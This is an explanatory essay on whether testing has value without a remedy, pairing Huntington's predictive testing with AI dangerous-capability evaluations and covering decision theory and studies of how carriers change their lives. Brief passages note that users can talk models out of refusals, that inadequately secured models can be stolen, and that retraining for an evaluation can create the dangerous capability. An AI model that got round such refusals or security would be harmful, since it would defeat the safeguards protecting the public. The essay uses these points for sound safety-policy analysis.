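# The value of testing when no effective response yet exists

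## What it means to test without an effective response

Doctors and AI developers both test for dangers that they may be unable to reduce. The standard medical example is the predictive test for Huntington's disease, which can show whether a person without symptoms will, or may, develop the disease. No approved treatment prevents or slows it. AI developers use evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluations discussed here are mainly tests for capabilities that could cause serious harm. A common objection to both kinds of testing is that accurate detection is useless without an effective response, meaning an action available now that makes the detected harm less likely or less severe. The usual reply is that some people take the Huntington's test anyway, for reasons that have little to do with treatment, and that AI evaluations might be useful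 in a similar way.

### A person at risk and a developer

Suppose a 25-year-old woman has a father with Huntington's disease. GeneReviews' *Huntington Disease*, a clinical reference chapter, describes a progressive disorder of movement, thinking and mood that begins at about 45 on average, with a median survival of 15 to 18 years after onset. Too many repeats of the three-letter DNA sequence CAG in the HTT gene cause the disease. One expanded copy of the gene is enough, so each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance at birth of having inherited it.

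A laboratory can test for Huntington's disease by counting the CAG repeats in a person's huntingtin gene. Someone with 26 or fewer will not develop the disease, and someone with 27 to 35 would not normally develop it, though their child might inherit a longer repeat. People with 36 to 39 may or may not develop it, and those with 40 or more should expect to, given a normal lifespan. Longer repeats bring earlier onset, but the count does not give a date. *Neurodegenerative Diseases* notes that repeat length alone cannot fully explain when symptoms start.

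A Huntington's test result would not help a doctor slow the disease, and Ballard, Doheny and colleagues (2024) link the ambivalence of people at risk to this fact in *Predictive genetic testing for Huntington's disease*. According to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, those who take the test want to end the uncertainty and plan their lives, while many others decline because they fear a bad result, worry about their children or prefer not to know. *A Scoping Review of the Lived Experiences of Individuals With Huntington's Disease* reports that young adults also give as a reason for declining that the test will not change their genes or prevent the disease.

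The AI case needs a little more setting up. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break the evaluation of an existing model into four steps. For a model that might help people break into computer systems, the steps would run roughly like this:

1. Threat. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, say by helping an intruder into a power company's network.
2. Proxy task. They design a task that stands in for the harm, such as breaking into a practice network.
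3. Attempt. They try to get the model to do the task.
4. Triggered action. If the model succeeds, the developer does something about it: it holds back the release, or it stops training until it has resolved the risk.

(If the model fails, developers tend to infer that it is safe, which assumes among other things that the evaluators tried hard enough.)

Suppose the model succeeds and its developer has no safeguard, such as refusal training, access limits or security controls, that would reduce the danger enough. Users can talk the model out of its refusals, and the company's security would not stop a determined thief from copying it. Holding back the release may not help much either. Barnett and Thiergart report that developers themselves acknowledge some systems may not be safe even to create, because someone could steal an inadequately secured model and use it to cause harm.

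The developer has carried out the first three steps but has no response for the fourth. It has found that the model did a particular task under particular conditions, and the dispute is about what that finding is worth when there is no action for it to trigger. Barnett and Thiergart partly support the defenders of testing. They think evaluators should probably run evaluations even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, because the results give information about capabilities. But they also want regulation that halts development if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger.

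### The objection and the counterargument

In premises, the objection runs:

1. A test does good only by changing what somebody does.
2. Where no effective response exists, nothing useful changes.
3. So where no effective response exists, the test does no good.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. The idea that a test is valuable because it changes what people do has respectable support. Bilkey, Burns and colleagues (2019) observe in *Genomic Testing for Human Health and Disease Across the Life Cycle* that clinicians may decline to recommend a genomic test whose results are unlikely to affect care. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the same standard to AI in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, writing that the practical value of a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on whether its findings inform deployment decisions. Neither paper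 concludes that testing without a remedy is pointless.

The counterargument accepts all this but holds that testing still changes something useful. An effective response is, by definition, an action against the detected harm, so people may still be able to use the result in other ways when no such response exists. The objection sounds stronger than it is because it is easy to confuse being unable to act against the harm with being unable to help at all.

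*Problems with Social Cognition and Decision-Making in Huntington's Disease* describes other decisions that carriers (people who have the gene expansion) face: whether to have children and by what method, when to tell a partner or an employer, whether to write an advance directive or name someone to decide on their behalf, and whether to join experimental studies. None of these alters the course of the carrier's own disease. The developer with no safeguard might likewise inform a regulator or warn other developers. Whether a test result leads to any of these actions, and whether they do any good, are empirical questions that have to be settled separately for each action.

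Relief from uncertainty is a benefit that does not fit the counterargument well. A woman who learns that she is not a carrier may feel enormous relief and still live exactly as she would have without the test. If her relief counts as a good, then the counterargument's first premise is also false, and the counterargument fails for a different reason. This reply should be kept separate from the other one, because people do give relief from uncertainty as a reason for taking the Huntington's test, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be when a company tests a model.

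### Accuracy, clinical utility and personal utility

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three properties of a test, and the Huntington's test shows how far apart they can be.

Accuracy has two parts, which Bunnik, Schermer and Janssens (2011) call analytical and clinical validity in *Personal genome testing*. Analytical validity is whether the laboratory correctly measures the genetic variant, and clinical validity is whether the variant separates people who will develop the disease from people who will not. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a genetic profile that puts people's risk of major depression between 14% and 21%, when the population average is 17%, is no use for prediction however well the laboratory reads the DNA. The Huntington's test does well on both, but GeneReviews notes that the current method undercounts by two repeats in people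 with an unusual sequence within the repeated stretch of DNA, so some of those with a reported 34 or 35 repeats have 36 or 37 and can fall ill.

Clinical utility is the degree to which using a test improves health outcomes. The predictive Huntington's test has very little of it. Drugs exist for the symptoms, including several for chorea, the involuntary jerking that is the disease's best-known sign. But a neurologist would prescribe them once the jerking began, whether or not the patient had taken a test twenty years earlier. A treatment adds to the value of a test only if the result would change how somebody uses the treatment. Bunnik and colleagues make a similar point about type 2 diabetes, where weight loss, exercise and quitting smoking are good advice for everyone, so a genetic risk score adds very little.

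Personal utility covers the benefits of a result other than better health, such as planning, reproductive choice or relief from uncertainty. Bunnik and colleagues treat Huntington's disease as the paradigm case of testing for these reasons. But an expected benefit can also turn out to be harmful. *Living with Risk, Aging with Uncertainty*, a narrative review, found that even people with a negative result may feel guilt and struggle to find their place in the family again.

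Definitions of these terms vary. Wiedower, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Value of a Genetic Diagnosis*, found definitions of clinical utility ranging from the narrow (better health through effective intervention) to the wide (any outcome that matters to patients and families). On the widest definition, the Huntington's test has clinical utility, but that answers the objection only by redefining the term. The narrow definition keeps the disagreement visible. The review also found that some writers recognise personal utility only where people can use the information for decisions or actions. That restriction repeats the objection's first premise and leaves out relief.

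### Four situations that "no response" can describe

People say "there is nothing to be done" in at least four different situations, and the objection to testing is stronger in some than in others.

Sometimes nothing can change the outcome, as when a carrier's disease will run its whole course before any therapy arrives. Similarly, suppose a developer publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so that anyone can copy and run it, and evaluators discover a dangerous capability a month later. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that delayed action may prevent additional harm without reversing effects that have already spread. If nobody can protect the likely targets either, no effective response remains. The objection applies fully in such cases, and the counterargument has to rest entirely on benefits other than reducing the harm.

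In other cases a response exists but nobody has committed to it. Someone who learns of a raised risk of type 2 diabetes can exercise and lose weight, but may not intend to do either. AI developers can be in a similar position. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 25% for proof that its protective measures would be sufficient, because the company had promised to check that its safeguards were adequate without explaining how it would check or what standard it would use. A company with a policy like that can run every test on its list and never get a result that requires it to act. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it may also recognise a risk and deploy anyway because it expects its competitors to deploy.

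The objection does not cover such cases, because an effective response is available. What a critic can fairly say is that the test will do no good because nobody will act on it. That may well be true, but it is a forecast about people's conduct, and a test result is one of the things that might change their conduct. A good many AI cases that look like cases of no response probably belong here. Declining to release a model is nearly always possible, if expensive, and even the developer whose model is too dangerous to keep could delete it. (Deletion achieves less if a rival is about to train a model with the same capability, in which case the effective response lies partly with the rival.)

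In some cases, the tester cannot respond but someone else can. A pathologist who runs genetic tests after a sudden unexplained death cannot help the person who died, but the results can inform the family's healthcare decisions. Bilkey and colleagues give the example of inherited heart-rhythm disorders, which such tests can identify as the cause of death. Relatives who share the variant can then get treatment. Similarly, an AI developer might find that its model is very good at discovering flaws in widely used software. The developer cannot repair other people's software, but the maintainers can if they are told in time. The objection applies to such cases only if "no response" means "no response by whoever ran the test", and there is no obvious reason to count only the tester's options.

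Finally, a response may not exist yet but may come later, and Huntington's disease may now be in this category. On 2 November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted an application for AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons deliver into the brain in a single operation to lower production of the huntingtin protein. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a decision. AMT-130 would be the first approved treatment to slow the disease, but the evidence is mixed. BioSpace's *UniQure snags May Day decision date for Huntington’s gene therapy* reports 75% slower progression at three years, but four-year data that analysts called "weaker than expected". HDBuzz explains that the main comparison was with similar people in an observational study, not with a placebo group.

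The objection therefore holds only provisionally for the woman of 25, who has perhaps twenty years before symptoms. No effective response exists today, but neither she nor her doctors can know when she is tested whether one will arrive in those twenty years, so they can't conclude that her result will never be of medical use.

AI evaluators have a procedure based on the same hope. Barnett and Thiergart describe testing future models for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one does. If a model shows them, the developer stops until it has put sufficient precautions in place. This works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is large enough for evaluators to catch the precursor and stop further development in time. Somebody also has to build the precautions and needs a reason to do so, and *Capability-Based Planning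 for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives grounds for doubt about some of them. The incentive to build detection and monitoring arises when somebody decides on a risky action, before any failure, but the incentive to build containment and repair arises only after something has gone wrong.

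## How to calculate what a test result is worth

Decision theorists work out the value of information by comparing two expectations. The first is how well a person can expect to do if she sees the test result and then picks the best act in light of it. The second is how well she can expect to do if she picks one act now, without the result. The value of the test is the first minus the second, minus whatever the test costs. In symbols:

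V = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s) − c

Here e is a possible result, s is a possible state of the world (such as being a carrier), a is an act, and c is the cost of the test. P(e) is the probability of result e, P(s | e) is the probability of state s given that result, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a when s is true, meaning how good the outcome is for her. "Max" means choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Any value the test has comes from her being able to choose a different act for each result, as in the first term, instead of one act for every case, as in the second.

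### A worked example

Suppose the 25-year-old woman whose father has Huntington's disease is deciding between two plans. On the long-term plan, she trains for a career that takes a long time to build, saves for old age and puts off much of what she wants to do until her fifties. On the short-term plan, she starts with the things she would otherwise put off. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | Not a carrier | Carrier |
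|---|---|---|
| Long-term plan | 100 | 30 |
| Short-term plan | 80 | 50 |

Her chance of being a carrier is 0.5. Without a test, the long-term plan has an expected value of 65 (half of 100 plus half of 30), and so does the short-term plan (half of 80 plus half of 50). With a perfect and free test, she takes the long-term plan if she is not a carrier and the short-term plan if she is. Her expected value is then 75 (half of 100 plus half of 50), so the test is worth 10.

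The calculation assumes no effective treatment, so a carrier who takes the test falls ill at the same age as one who doesn't. She gains only because she avoids following the wrong plan during her healthy years.

A bad result still lowers her expectations from 65 to 50. Bradley and Steele (2016) stress in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the value of evidence is an average taken before it arrives, and that a person may get unlucky. But the result did not make her a carrier. A carrier who skips the test gets 50 if she happens to pick the short-term plan and 30 if she doesn't.

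The result changes nothing if she can't choose the short-term plan, perhaps because she has debts and a family to support and can't afford to live any differently. She then takes the long-term plan whatever the result, so she expects 65 with or without the test, and the test is worth 0. The objection to testing describes this situation.

### Errors and starting risk

Suppose the test has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of carriers) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of non-carriers). The real Huntington's test is much better, but these figures show how errors reduce a test's value. Of 100 women in her position, 50 are carriers. The test flags 40 of them and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5 of the 50 non-carriers and clears the other 45. On average, the 45 women with a positive result do best on the short-term plan, and the 55 with a negative result do best on the long-term plan. The test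 misleads 15 of the 100 women, and each of them loses 20 points by following the wrong plan. These errors lower the average payoff by 3 points, to 72, so the test is worth 7 points.

The value also depends on how undecided the person was before the test. With these payoffs, the short-term plan is better only if the chance of being a carrier is above 50%, so the woman at exactly 50% has the most to gain. Someone at 25%, roughly the risk for a person with an affected grandparent and a healthy, untested parent, would gain 5 from a perfect test.

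Someone with a 10% chance of being a carrier would gain nothing from the test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In 100 such people, it flags 8 of the 10 carriers and 9 of the 90 non-carriers, so a positive result raises a person's chance of being a carrier from 10% to 47%. That isn't enough to make the short-term plan the better one, so she would keep to the long-term plan whatever the result. A test can therefore be informative and still be worth nothing, even to someone who has a second plan available.

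### Treatments that may come later

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a treatment worth 30 points to a carrier will arrive in time, and that only carriers who already know their status can use it. These figures are not an estimate for AMT-130, the gene therapy now before the FDA. A carrier who has taken the perfect test then expects 56 points instead of 50, because a 20% chance of 30 is worth 6. The woman's expectation with the test rises from 75 to 78, so the test is worth 13. Even without the short-term plan, the test would be worth 3, because it would allow her to use the treatment if she is a carrier and it arrives in time.

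The extra 3 points depend on the condition that only tested carriers can use the treatment. If she could wait to test until regulators approve the drug and then start it immediately, she would get its benefit without testing now, and testing now would be worth 10 again. So anyone who cites future treatments to defend early testing needs to explain why knowing early matters. For instance, the drug might work only if the patient starts it before symptoms appear, and people might not get round to testing in time.

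Waiting also keeps an option open. If she declines the test this year, she can still take it next year, but once she knows the result she cannot unlearn it. This is a reason to wait only if knowing the result could harm her.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces a version of the idea to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. The editor's preamble to Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, published posthumously in 1990, credits Ramsey with a proof.

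The worked example illustrates the proof. With the test, the woman takes the best plan in each column of the table, and the average of their values, 100 and 50, is 75. Without it, she averages each row and takes the higher average, but both are 65. Bradley and Steele summarise the reasoning by saying that an average of maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes a simpler argument by the statistician L. J. Savage, that "the person is free to ignore the observation". If she can always do what she would have done without the result, having it cannot leave her with a worse set of choices.

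Skyrms also explains that the gain from a test with two possible results is zero when both results lead to the same act or when the person is already certain which one she will get. Only the first condition matters for the objection.

Good's proof relies on several assumptions. The information must be free, which Bradley and Steele take to mean that learning the result does not itself make any outcome better or worse. Learning it must not change the state of the world. The person must update her beliefs by the standard rule (moving from P(s) to P(s | e) when she sees e), must then choose the act with the highest expected utility, and must know in advance that she will do both. She must also have a definite probability for each state. Each of these assumptions can fail in the kinds of testing discussed here.

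### When free information does harm

Other people may react to her knowing the result. Wheeler describes a game from the economist Martin Osborne with two players and two equally likely states of the world. When neither player knows the state, player 2's best move is a safe one that suits them both, and each gets 2. Now suppose player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows this. Player 2 can then do better by choosing the move that suits the true state, but that move would leave a cooperative player 1 with nothing. Player 1 expects this and switches to a move that guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1. Player 2 then gets at most 1.5, which is less than without the information, even though the information was free and accurate.

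An insurer could do the same to the woman at risk. Say it charges her an ordinary premium until it learns that she has taken the test, then demands the result and raises the premium for carriers, leaving them 25 points worse off. Her expected loss is 12.5 points, more than the 10 she gains from better planning. If she could test in secret, she would keep all 10, because the insurer would not know to demand the result. Competing AI developers can be in a similar position.

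Testing can also change what is being tested. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The Huntington's test doesn't have this problem, because a blood test doesn't change anyone's CAG repeats, but an AI evaluation can. For example, evaluators might retrain a model to find out whether someone could make it break into power networks. If they succeed, they have created a model that does this, and a thief could take it. That risk belongs in the calculation even if the evaluation itself cost little to run.

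The most important exception for Huntington's disease is that beliefs can be pleasant or unpleasant in themselves. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, but if she first reads a summary that names the villain, she will enjoy the novel less and choose the biography, so she is better off not reading the summary. Bradley and Steele would say that the information was never free, because knowing the ending changes how good the outcomes are.

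Either description gives the same arithmetic. Suppose that, compared with remaining uncertain, the woman loses 25 points from dread if she learns she is a carrier and gains 5 points from relief if she learns she is clear. The average effect is a loss of 10, which cancels the gain from planning, so the perfect test is worth 0. If instead she loses 5 from dread and gains 15 from relief, the average effect is a gain of 5 and the test is worth 15. It would still be worth 5 if she had only one plan. Such feelings about the future, which economists call anticipatory utility, can make a test worth more or less than its effect on her decisions alone.

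People can also misread results. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone who is unsure whether she will update correctly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the person at 10% risk knows that she would treat a positive result from the imperfect test as proof. After a positive result, she would switch to the short-term plan even though she still had a 53% chance of being clear, and her expected payoff from taking the test would fall from 93 to 92.8. The loss is tiny here, but it grows if the test raises more false alarms or if the mistaken plan does more harm. A developer that took a failed attempt at a dangerous task as proof of safety would be making the same kind of mistake with a negative result.

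Wheeler rejects the common view that free information can hurt only when other people are involved. His argument concerns people who cannot put a definite number on a probability, and Bradley and Steele cite Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) among those who had already shown that such people may effectively pay to avoid free evidence. In Bradley and Steele's own example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are split between the urns. A coin toss picks an urn, and a bet pays 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. Someone then offers to tell a bettor which urn the coin picked. That urn might contain anything from no black marbles to ten, so once she knows which it is, the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If she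 judges acts by their worst case, she will turn the bet down and end up with 0. Foreseeing this, she would pay up to 1 not to be told.

The woman at risk doesn't have this problem, because her chance is a definite 50%. Evaluators of AI models probably do, because nobody can say precisely how likely a model that breaks into a practice network is to break into a real one. Even so, the example seems to be a stronger argument against judging by the worst case than against testing. Bradley and Steele show that a more permissive rule, which excludes only options that are clearly worse than another, never requires anyone to pay to stay ignorant, although it sometimes allows it.

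### What the objection assumes

The objection's first premise, that a test does good only by changing what somebody does, is correct about instrumental value, meaning value as a means to something else. If the same act is best after every result, the first two terms of the formula are equal and only the cost remains. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the benefit comes from making your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking helps only when it is a way to do this. They imagine a computer that places a bet according to what a coin is made of, which the bettor never learns. In principle, the woman could likewise leave her result with an adviser who arranged her savings to suit it and told her nothing. She would get some of the benefit of planning without the dread, as long as she didn't work out the result from her bank statements. Relief is still an exception to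 the premise, but its value isn't instrumental.

The second premise, that nothing useful changes when no effective response exists, has no such support. The acts in the formula include anything the person could do, not only treatment. Anyone who goes straight from "there is no treatment" to "the test is worthless" has removed the short-term plan from the table without giving a reason.

A critic could, however, dispute the numbers. If the short-term plan were worth 35 to a carrier, not 50, a perfect test would be worth only 2.5, and a modest amount of dread would cancel that benefit. The critic might also doubt that people change their plans after a bad result. Either objection would need evidence about how people live after a test.

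The same standard applies to people who defend AI evaluations. They have to name something that would change depending on the result, not just list things a developer could do after finding a dangerous capability, such as warning a regulator. If the developer would send the same warning whether or not the model broke into the practice network, and the regulator would respond the same way, the evaluation has added nothing. But if the regulator would ignore a bare warning and act on one backed by a test result, the evaluation has changed an action, even though it is the regulator's rather than the developer's.

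## Life planning after a test for an untreatable disease

The woman in the worked example gained from the Huntington's test only because she would change her plans if she turned out to be a carrier. The evidence on whether people do this comes from what they say when they ask for the test or turn it down, and from what they do after they learn the result.

### Who takes the test, and why

*22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) covers 9,407 tests that 23 UK centres carried out between 1993 and 2014. The centres recorded why about half of the people tested had chosen to take the test, and people could give more than one reason. In a smaller study, *1993–2014*, researchers at the University of Genoa asked 120 applicants for the test a similar question.

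| Reason for testing | UK (4,743 people) | Genoa (120 people) |
|---|---|---|
| To know, or to reduce uncertainty | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| To plan for the future | 57.7% | 43.3% |
| To inform relatives (in Genoa, children) | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| To decide about having children | 23.0% | about 42% |

Planning is a common reason for testing in both places, but more people say they simply want to know. The two reasons overlap, since someone might want to end the uncertainty so that she can plan. Even so, roughly two in five of the UK group did not mention planning, and only 9.6% mentioned the hope of future treatments.

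The median age at testing in the UK was 37, and three quarters of those tested were 29 or older. Most had presumably finished their education and chosen a career before they learned their results. The 25-year-old in the example has more left to plan than the typical person tested.

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease never take the predictive test. Baig and colleagues estimate that 17.4% of UK adults at 50% risk did so between 1994 and 2014. Nobody keeps a list of people at risk, so the researchers estimated their number. They started from 12.3 patients per 100,000 adults, assumed 4.2 people at 50% risk for every patient, and added those who joined the at-risk population over the 21 years. Their figure implies about 48,000 people at risk, of whom about 8,400 took the test. Uptake is higher in studies that leave out the newcomers, and published estimates from different countries range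 from 5% to 44.7%. For the United States, Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) puts uptake at 10 to 15% of those who know they are at risk.

There has been much less research on people who decline testing. Anderson, Eberly and colleagues (2019), in *The choice not to undergo genetic testing for Huntington disease*, questioned 733 of them, all participants in PHAROS, a North American observational study of people at risk. The two main reasons, each cited by 66% of participants, were the lack of an effective cure or treatment and the inability to undo the knowledge. Most were not worried about the length or burden of the testing process.

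The first of those answers is the objection to testing, and it comes from the people with the most at stake. But the other answer suggests they think a result would make a difference, since permanence matters only if knowing could hurt. These participants seem to think a bad result would do harm, with no treatment to make up for it.

Some may also have been waiting for a treatment. When they joined, between 1999 and 2008, 53% were optimistic that one to postpone the disease would arrive within ten years, but none did.

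People can also decline testing because they expect a result to change their plans and see that change as a drawback. *Reasons for and against presymptomatic genetic testing in frontotemporal dementia*, an interview study of families with another inherited and untreatable brain disease, lists planning of care, work and life experiences among the reasons to test. Among the reasons not to test, it lists not wanting to adapt life decisions to being a carrier.

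### What carriers do differently

The reasons people give before a test don't show that anybody lived differently afterwards. The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013), which used data from the whole PHAROS study of 1,001 people at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada. None had taken the test when they joined. Over the following decade, investigators examined them roughly every nine months for signs of the disease and asked them to estimate their chance of carrying the gene expansion. Participants also filled in questionnaires about events in the past year.

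Eight of those events were choices. People who were certain they were carriers were more likely than people who were certain they were not to retire, to divorce, to make a major financial change, to change their recreation, and to become pregnant or have a partner who did. The two groups did not clearly differ in marriage, new jobs or church attendance. Adjusted for age, sex and education, retirement was more than twice as likely among the carriers. In a given year, they were also about 18 percentage points more likely to report a major financial change.

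Surprisingly, people who remained uncertain behaved like those who knew they were clear, rather than falling between them and known carriers. Even those with strong physical signs of the disease did so, except that they retired somewhat more often. Across the five choices together, people who knew they were carriers were about 10 percentage points more likely to make a change than people who knew they were not. Uncertain people with the strongest signs were only 2 points more likely, a difference that could easily be chance.

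In the worked example, people without a result seem to follow the long-term plan by default. A good result then does not change what they do, and all of the planning value comes from carriers who switch plans.

Whether these changes benefit carriers is less clear. Early retirement makes sense as a plan, because a carrier has fewer healthy years in which to enjoy it, but divorce is harder to describe that way. The questionnaire also did not establish what the financial changes were, and they included borrowing. A defender of testing first needs evidence that carriers who know their status live differently. These data provide it, but they don't show that the carriers live better.

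The comparison has other weaknesses. Only about 7% of participants, some 70 people, took the test during the study. Oster and colleagues had to infer the results from later examinations and from how sure participants said they were about their status. The group who were sure they were carriers also includes people who knew because of their symptoms, and they may retire because they can no longer do their jobs. Adjusting for the severity of movement symptoms didn't change the findings, but a movement score doesn't measure the disease's effects on thinking and mood. People who choose to test may also be the ones most prepared to rearrange their lives.

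### Education and smoking

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012) made a cleaner comparison in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, using only people who had taken the test before they had symptoms. Their data came from a different observational study, COHORT. Everyone in the comparison had chosen to find out, and whether they were carriers was a matter of chance, so carriers and non-carriers should have been alike until they got their results. Among those who tested before the age of 30, people who learned they were carriers were about 30 percentage points less likely to complete college.

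The researchers also checked people who had tested at older ages, when most would have finished studying, and found that carriers and non-carriers had reached similar levels of education. This is what one would expect if the news caused the difference among the young, and it would be hard to explain if carriers were simply worse students. The finding may not extend to people who decline testing, because, as Oster and colleagues acknowledge, those who seek a test may react to it more strongly than others would.

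A second comparison is based on when symptoms began, so it doesn't depend on who chose to be tested. People whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were 33 percentage points less likely to complete college than people who had no symptoms by 35. Early illness could explain some of that gap, although the researchers argue that the first symptoms are too mild to keep anyone out of college.

Dropping out of college after a positive test can arguably count as a benefit of testing, because a degree takes several years to earn and its returns are spread over a whole career. By the researchers' estimates, a healthy 25-year-old carrier can expect to live about 20 years less than a non-carrier and to have about 35 fewer healthy years. She may reasonably prefer to spend her early twenties on something else. The same reasoning explains a less welcome finding, that people who learned they were carriers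 were much less likely to quit smoking. Quitting protects against illnesses that a carrier may not live long enough to get.

Both decisions are based on the disease's usual course. If a treatment such as AMT-130 slowed the disease substantially, a carrier who had left college at 21 and kept smoking would have planned for too short a life. So the prospect of a treatment is also a reason not to plan too firmly around a bad result.

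### Insurance

Carriers can also buy insurance that covers long-term care, such as help at home or a place in a nursing home. Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Adverse Selection*, found that carriers were up to five times as likely as the general population to have this insurance. It is a sensible purchase for someone who will probably need years of care, even though it does not affect the disease.

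Other people pay for much of that value. An insurer that doesn't know who the carriers are charges them the ordinary premium and pays out far more than expected. It must then raise premiums for everyone, which drives away healthy customers and leaves a still costlier group behind. Economists call this adverse selection. Oster and colleagues argue that even a limited increase in genetic information might threaten the survival of private long-term-care insurance. An insurer that could demand test results would avoid the problem, but the carrier would then lose the gain, as in the earlier example of the raised premium. For society as a whole, a carrier's saving on insurance is mostly a transfer and shouldn't be added to the test's benefits at full value.

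Fear of insurers affects how people get tested. According to the 2013 PHAROS paper, many pay for the test themselves even though their insurance would cover it, probably to keep the result private. But this fear doesn't explain why so few people get tested at all. In Canada, where national health care removes most of this worry, about 7% of participants took the test before they had symptoms, compared with 5% in the United States.

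### Having children

A result is useful for reproductive decisions in a different way from career decisions because it also determines the next generation's risk. A woman who learns that she doesn't carry the expansion knows she can't pass it on. A carrier can decide against having children, or have them through IVF with genetic testing of the embryos. Some people in the UK records took the predictive test as part of an assisted-reproduction programme.

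People want this information, but what they do with it is much less certain. In the PHAROS data, participants under 40 who were certain they were carriers were, unexpectedly, more likely to report a pregnancy than those certain they were not. Oster and colleagues suggest that a shorter life expectancy may lead carriers to have children sooner, but they warn that the finding is based on very few people. It is probably best treated as a reminder that knowing someone's test result doesn't reveal what she will do with it.

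### A model of why people decline

The PHAROS findings are puzzling to economists. The laboratory charges around $200 to $300 for the test, and even with consultations the cost is small compared with what is at stake in decisions about retirement or children. When participants joined the study, 60% said a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason for not testing, while only 20% said this of the financial cost and 8% of the time involved.

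Oster and colleagues explain this with a model that includes anticipatory utility, meaning feelings such as dread and relief. A woman has probability p of being a carrier. In the first of two periods, she chooses a plan and looks forward to the life she expects. In the second, she falls ill or stays healthy, and lives with the plan she chose. Being healthy with the right plan is worth 1, and being ill with the right plan is worth 0. If she falls ill after planning for health, she loses a further Ω. Her feelings in the first period have weight δ, and the test costs C.

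The unusual assumption is that without a test she can believe whatever suits her, provided that she plans accordingly. She need not do this deliberately, and might simply ignore evidence that she doesn't like. In the lower range of risk, she does best by believing that she is clear and planning for a healthy life. Her total utility is then:

Without the test: δ + (1 − p) − pΩ

The first term is her enjoyment of the healthy future she expects. The remaining terms are what she will actually get on average, including the loss if she falls ill with the wrong plan. With the test, she always plans correctly, but she can look forward to good health only if she really is clear:

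With the test: (1 + δ)(1 − p) − C

Subtracting one from the other gives the value of testing:

V = p(Ω − δ) − C

The test changes her plan and expectations only if she is a carrier. If she is, she gains Ω by correcting her plan but loses δ because she can no longer enjoy expecting good health. If she is not, she was already expecting good health and planning for it, so the test only costs her C.

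In this example, a woman is at 50% risk, with Ω = 0.4 and C = 0.02. These numbers and the two values of δ are illustrative.

| | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without the test | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Utility with the test | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Value of testing | 0.03 | −0.02 |

A small difference in how much she cares about her expectations can change whether she should take the test. With these numbers, the dividing line is δ = 0.36. If δ is at least as large as Ω, she should never take a predictive test, however high her risk and even if the test is free. Planning is worth the same to her in both columns, but in the second she loses more by giving up her hopes than she gains from the better plan.

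In the model, when Ω is larger than δ, the value of testing rises with p until the risk is high enough for an untested person to start planning for illness. This would explain why PHAROS participants were more likely to test as signs of the disease appeared, although no treatment was available. The model may also explain why many people test after they already know from their symptoms that they are ill. By that stage a result can no longer spoil their hopes, and it may provide proof for a disability claim. In PHAROS, 30% of participants with acknowledged symptoms had taken the test, as had 75% of a similar group in COHORT.

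A model without anticipation can explain low uptake of testing only by exaggerating how much worse it is to plan wrongly for illness than to plan wrongly for health. For a person with a 90% chance of being a carrier to keep planning for health, the first mistake would have to be at least nine times as bad as the second. In the case of retirement, stopping work too early would have to be at least nine times as bad as stopping too late. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public which they would prefer if they couldn't retire at the ideal age, and the answers split evenly. The survey measured which mistake people preferred but not how strongly they preferred it, so it is only weak evidence against the model.

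### What the 2016 correction changes

The model depends on people being too optimistic, and the original evidence for that was partly wrong. The 2013 paper compared participants' estimates of their own risk with an "actual risk" calculated from physical signs, and reported over-optimism at every level of signs. In 2016, Oster and colleagues published a corrigendum because better data had become available and they had made an error in calculating the actual risk. In the corrected figures, people with few signs judge their risk accurately, while people with more advanced signs are still too optimistic, but by less than the paper had claimed.

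The correction does not affect what participants said about their own risk or what they did with their lives. But the claim that people with a more than 90% chance of being carriers behave like non-carriers is based on the same calculated risks, so that percentage is doubtful too.

The consequences are more serious for the model, which assumes that a healthy woman at 50% risk believes she will not get the disease. The corrected figures suggest that people like her know their odds. Suppose instead that she believes the true probability and that her feelings about the future are in proportion to it. Without the test, she dreads a future in which she may be both ill and badly prepared, whereas testing at least lets her know that her plan will be right. The value of testing becomes (1 + δ)pΩ − C, which is 0.24 for the woman with δ = 0.3, eight times the earlier figure. On these assumptions, nearly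 everybody at 50% risk should take the test.

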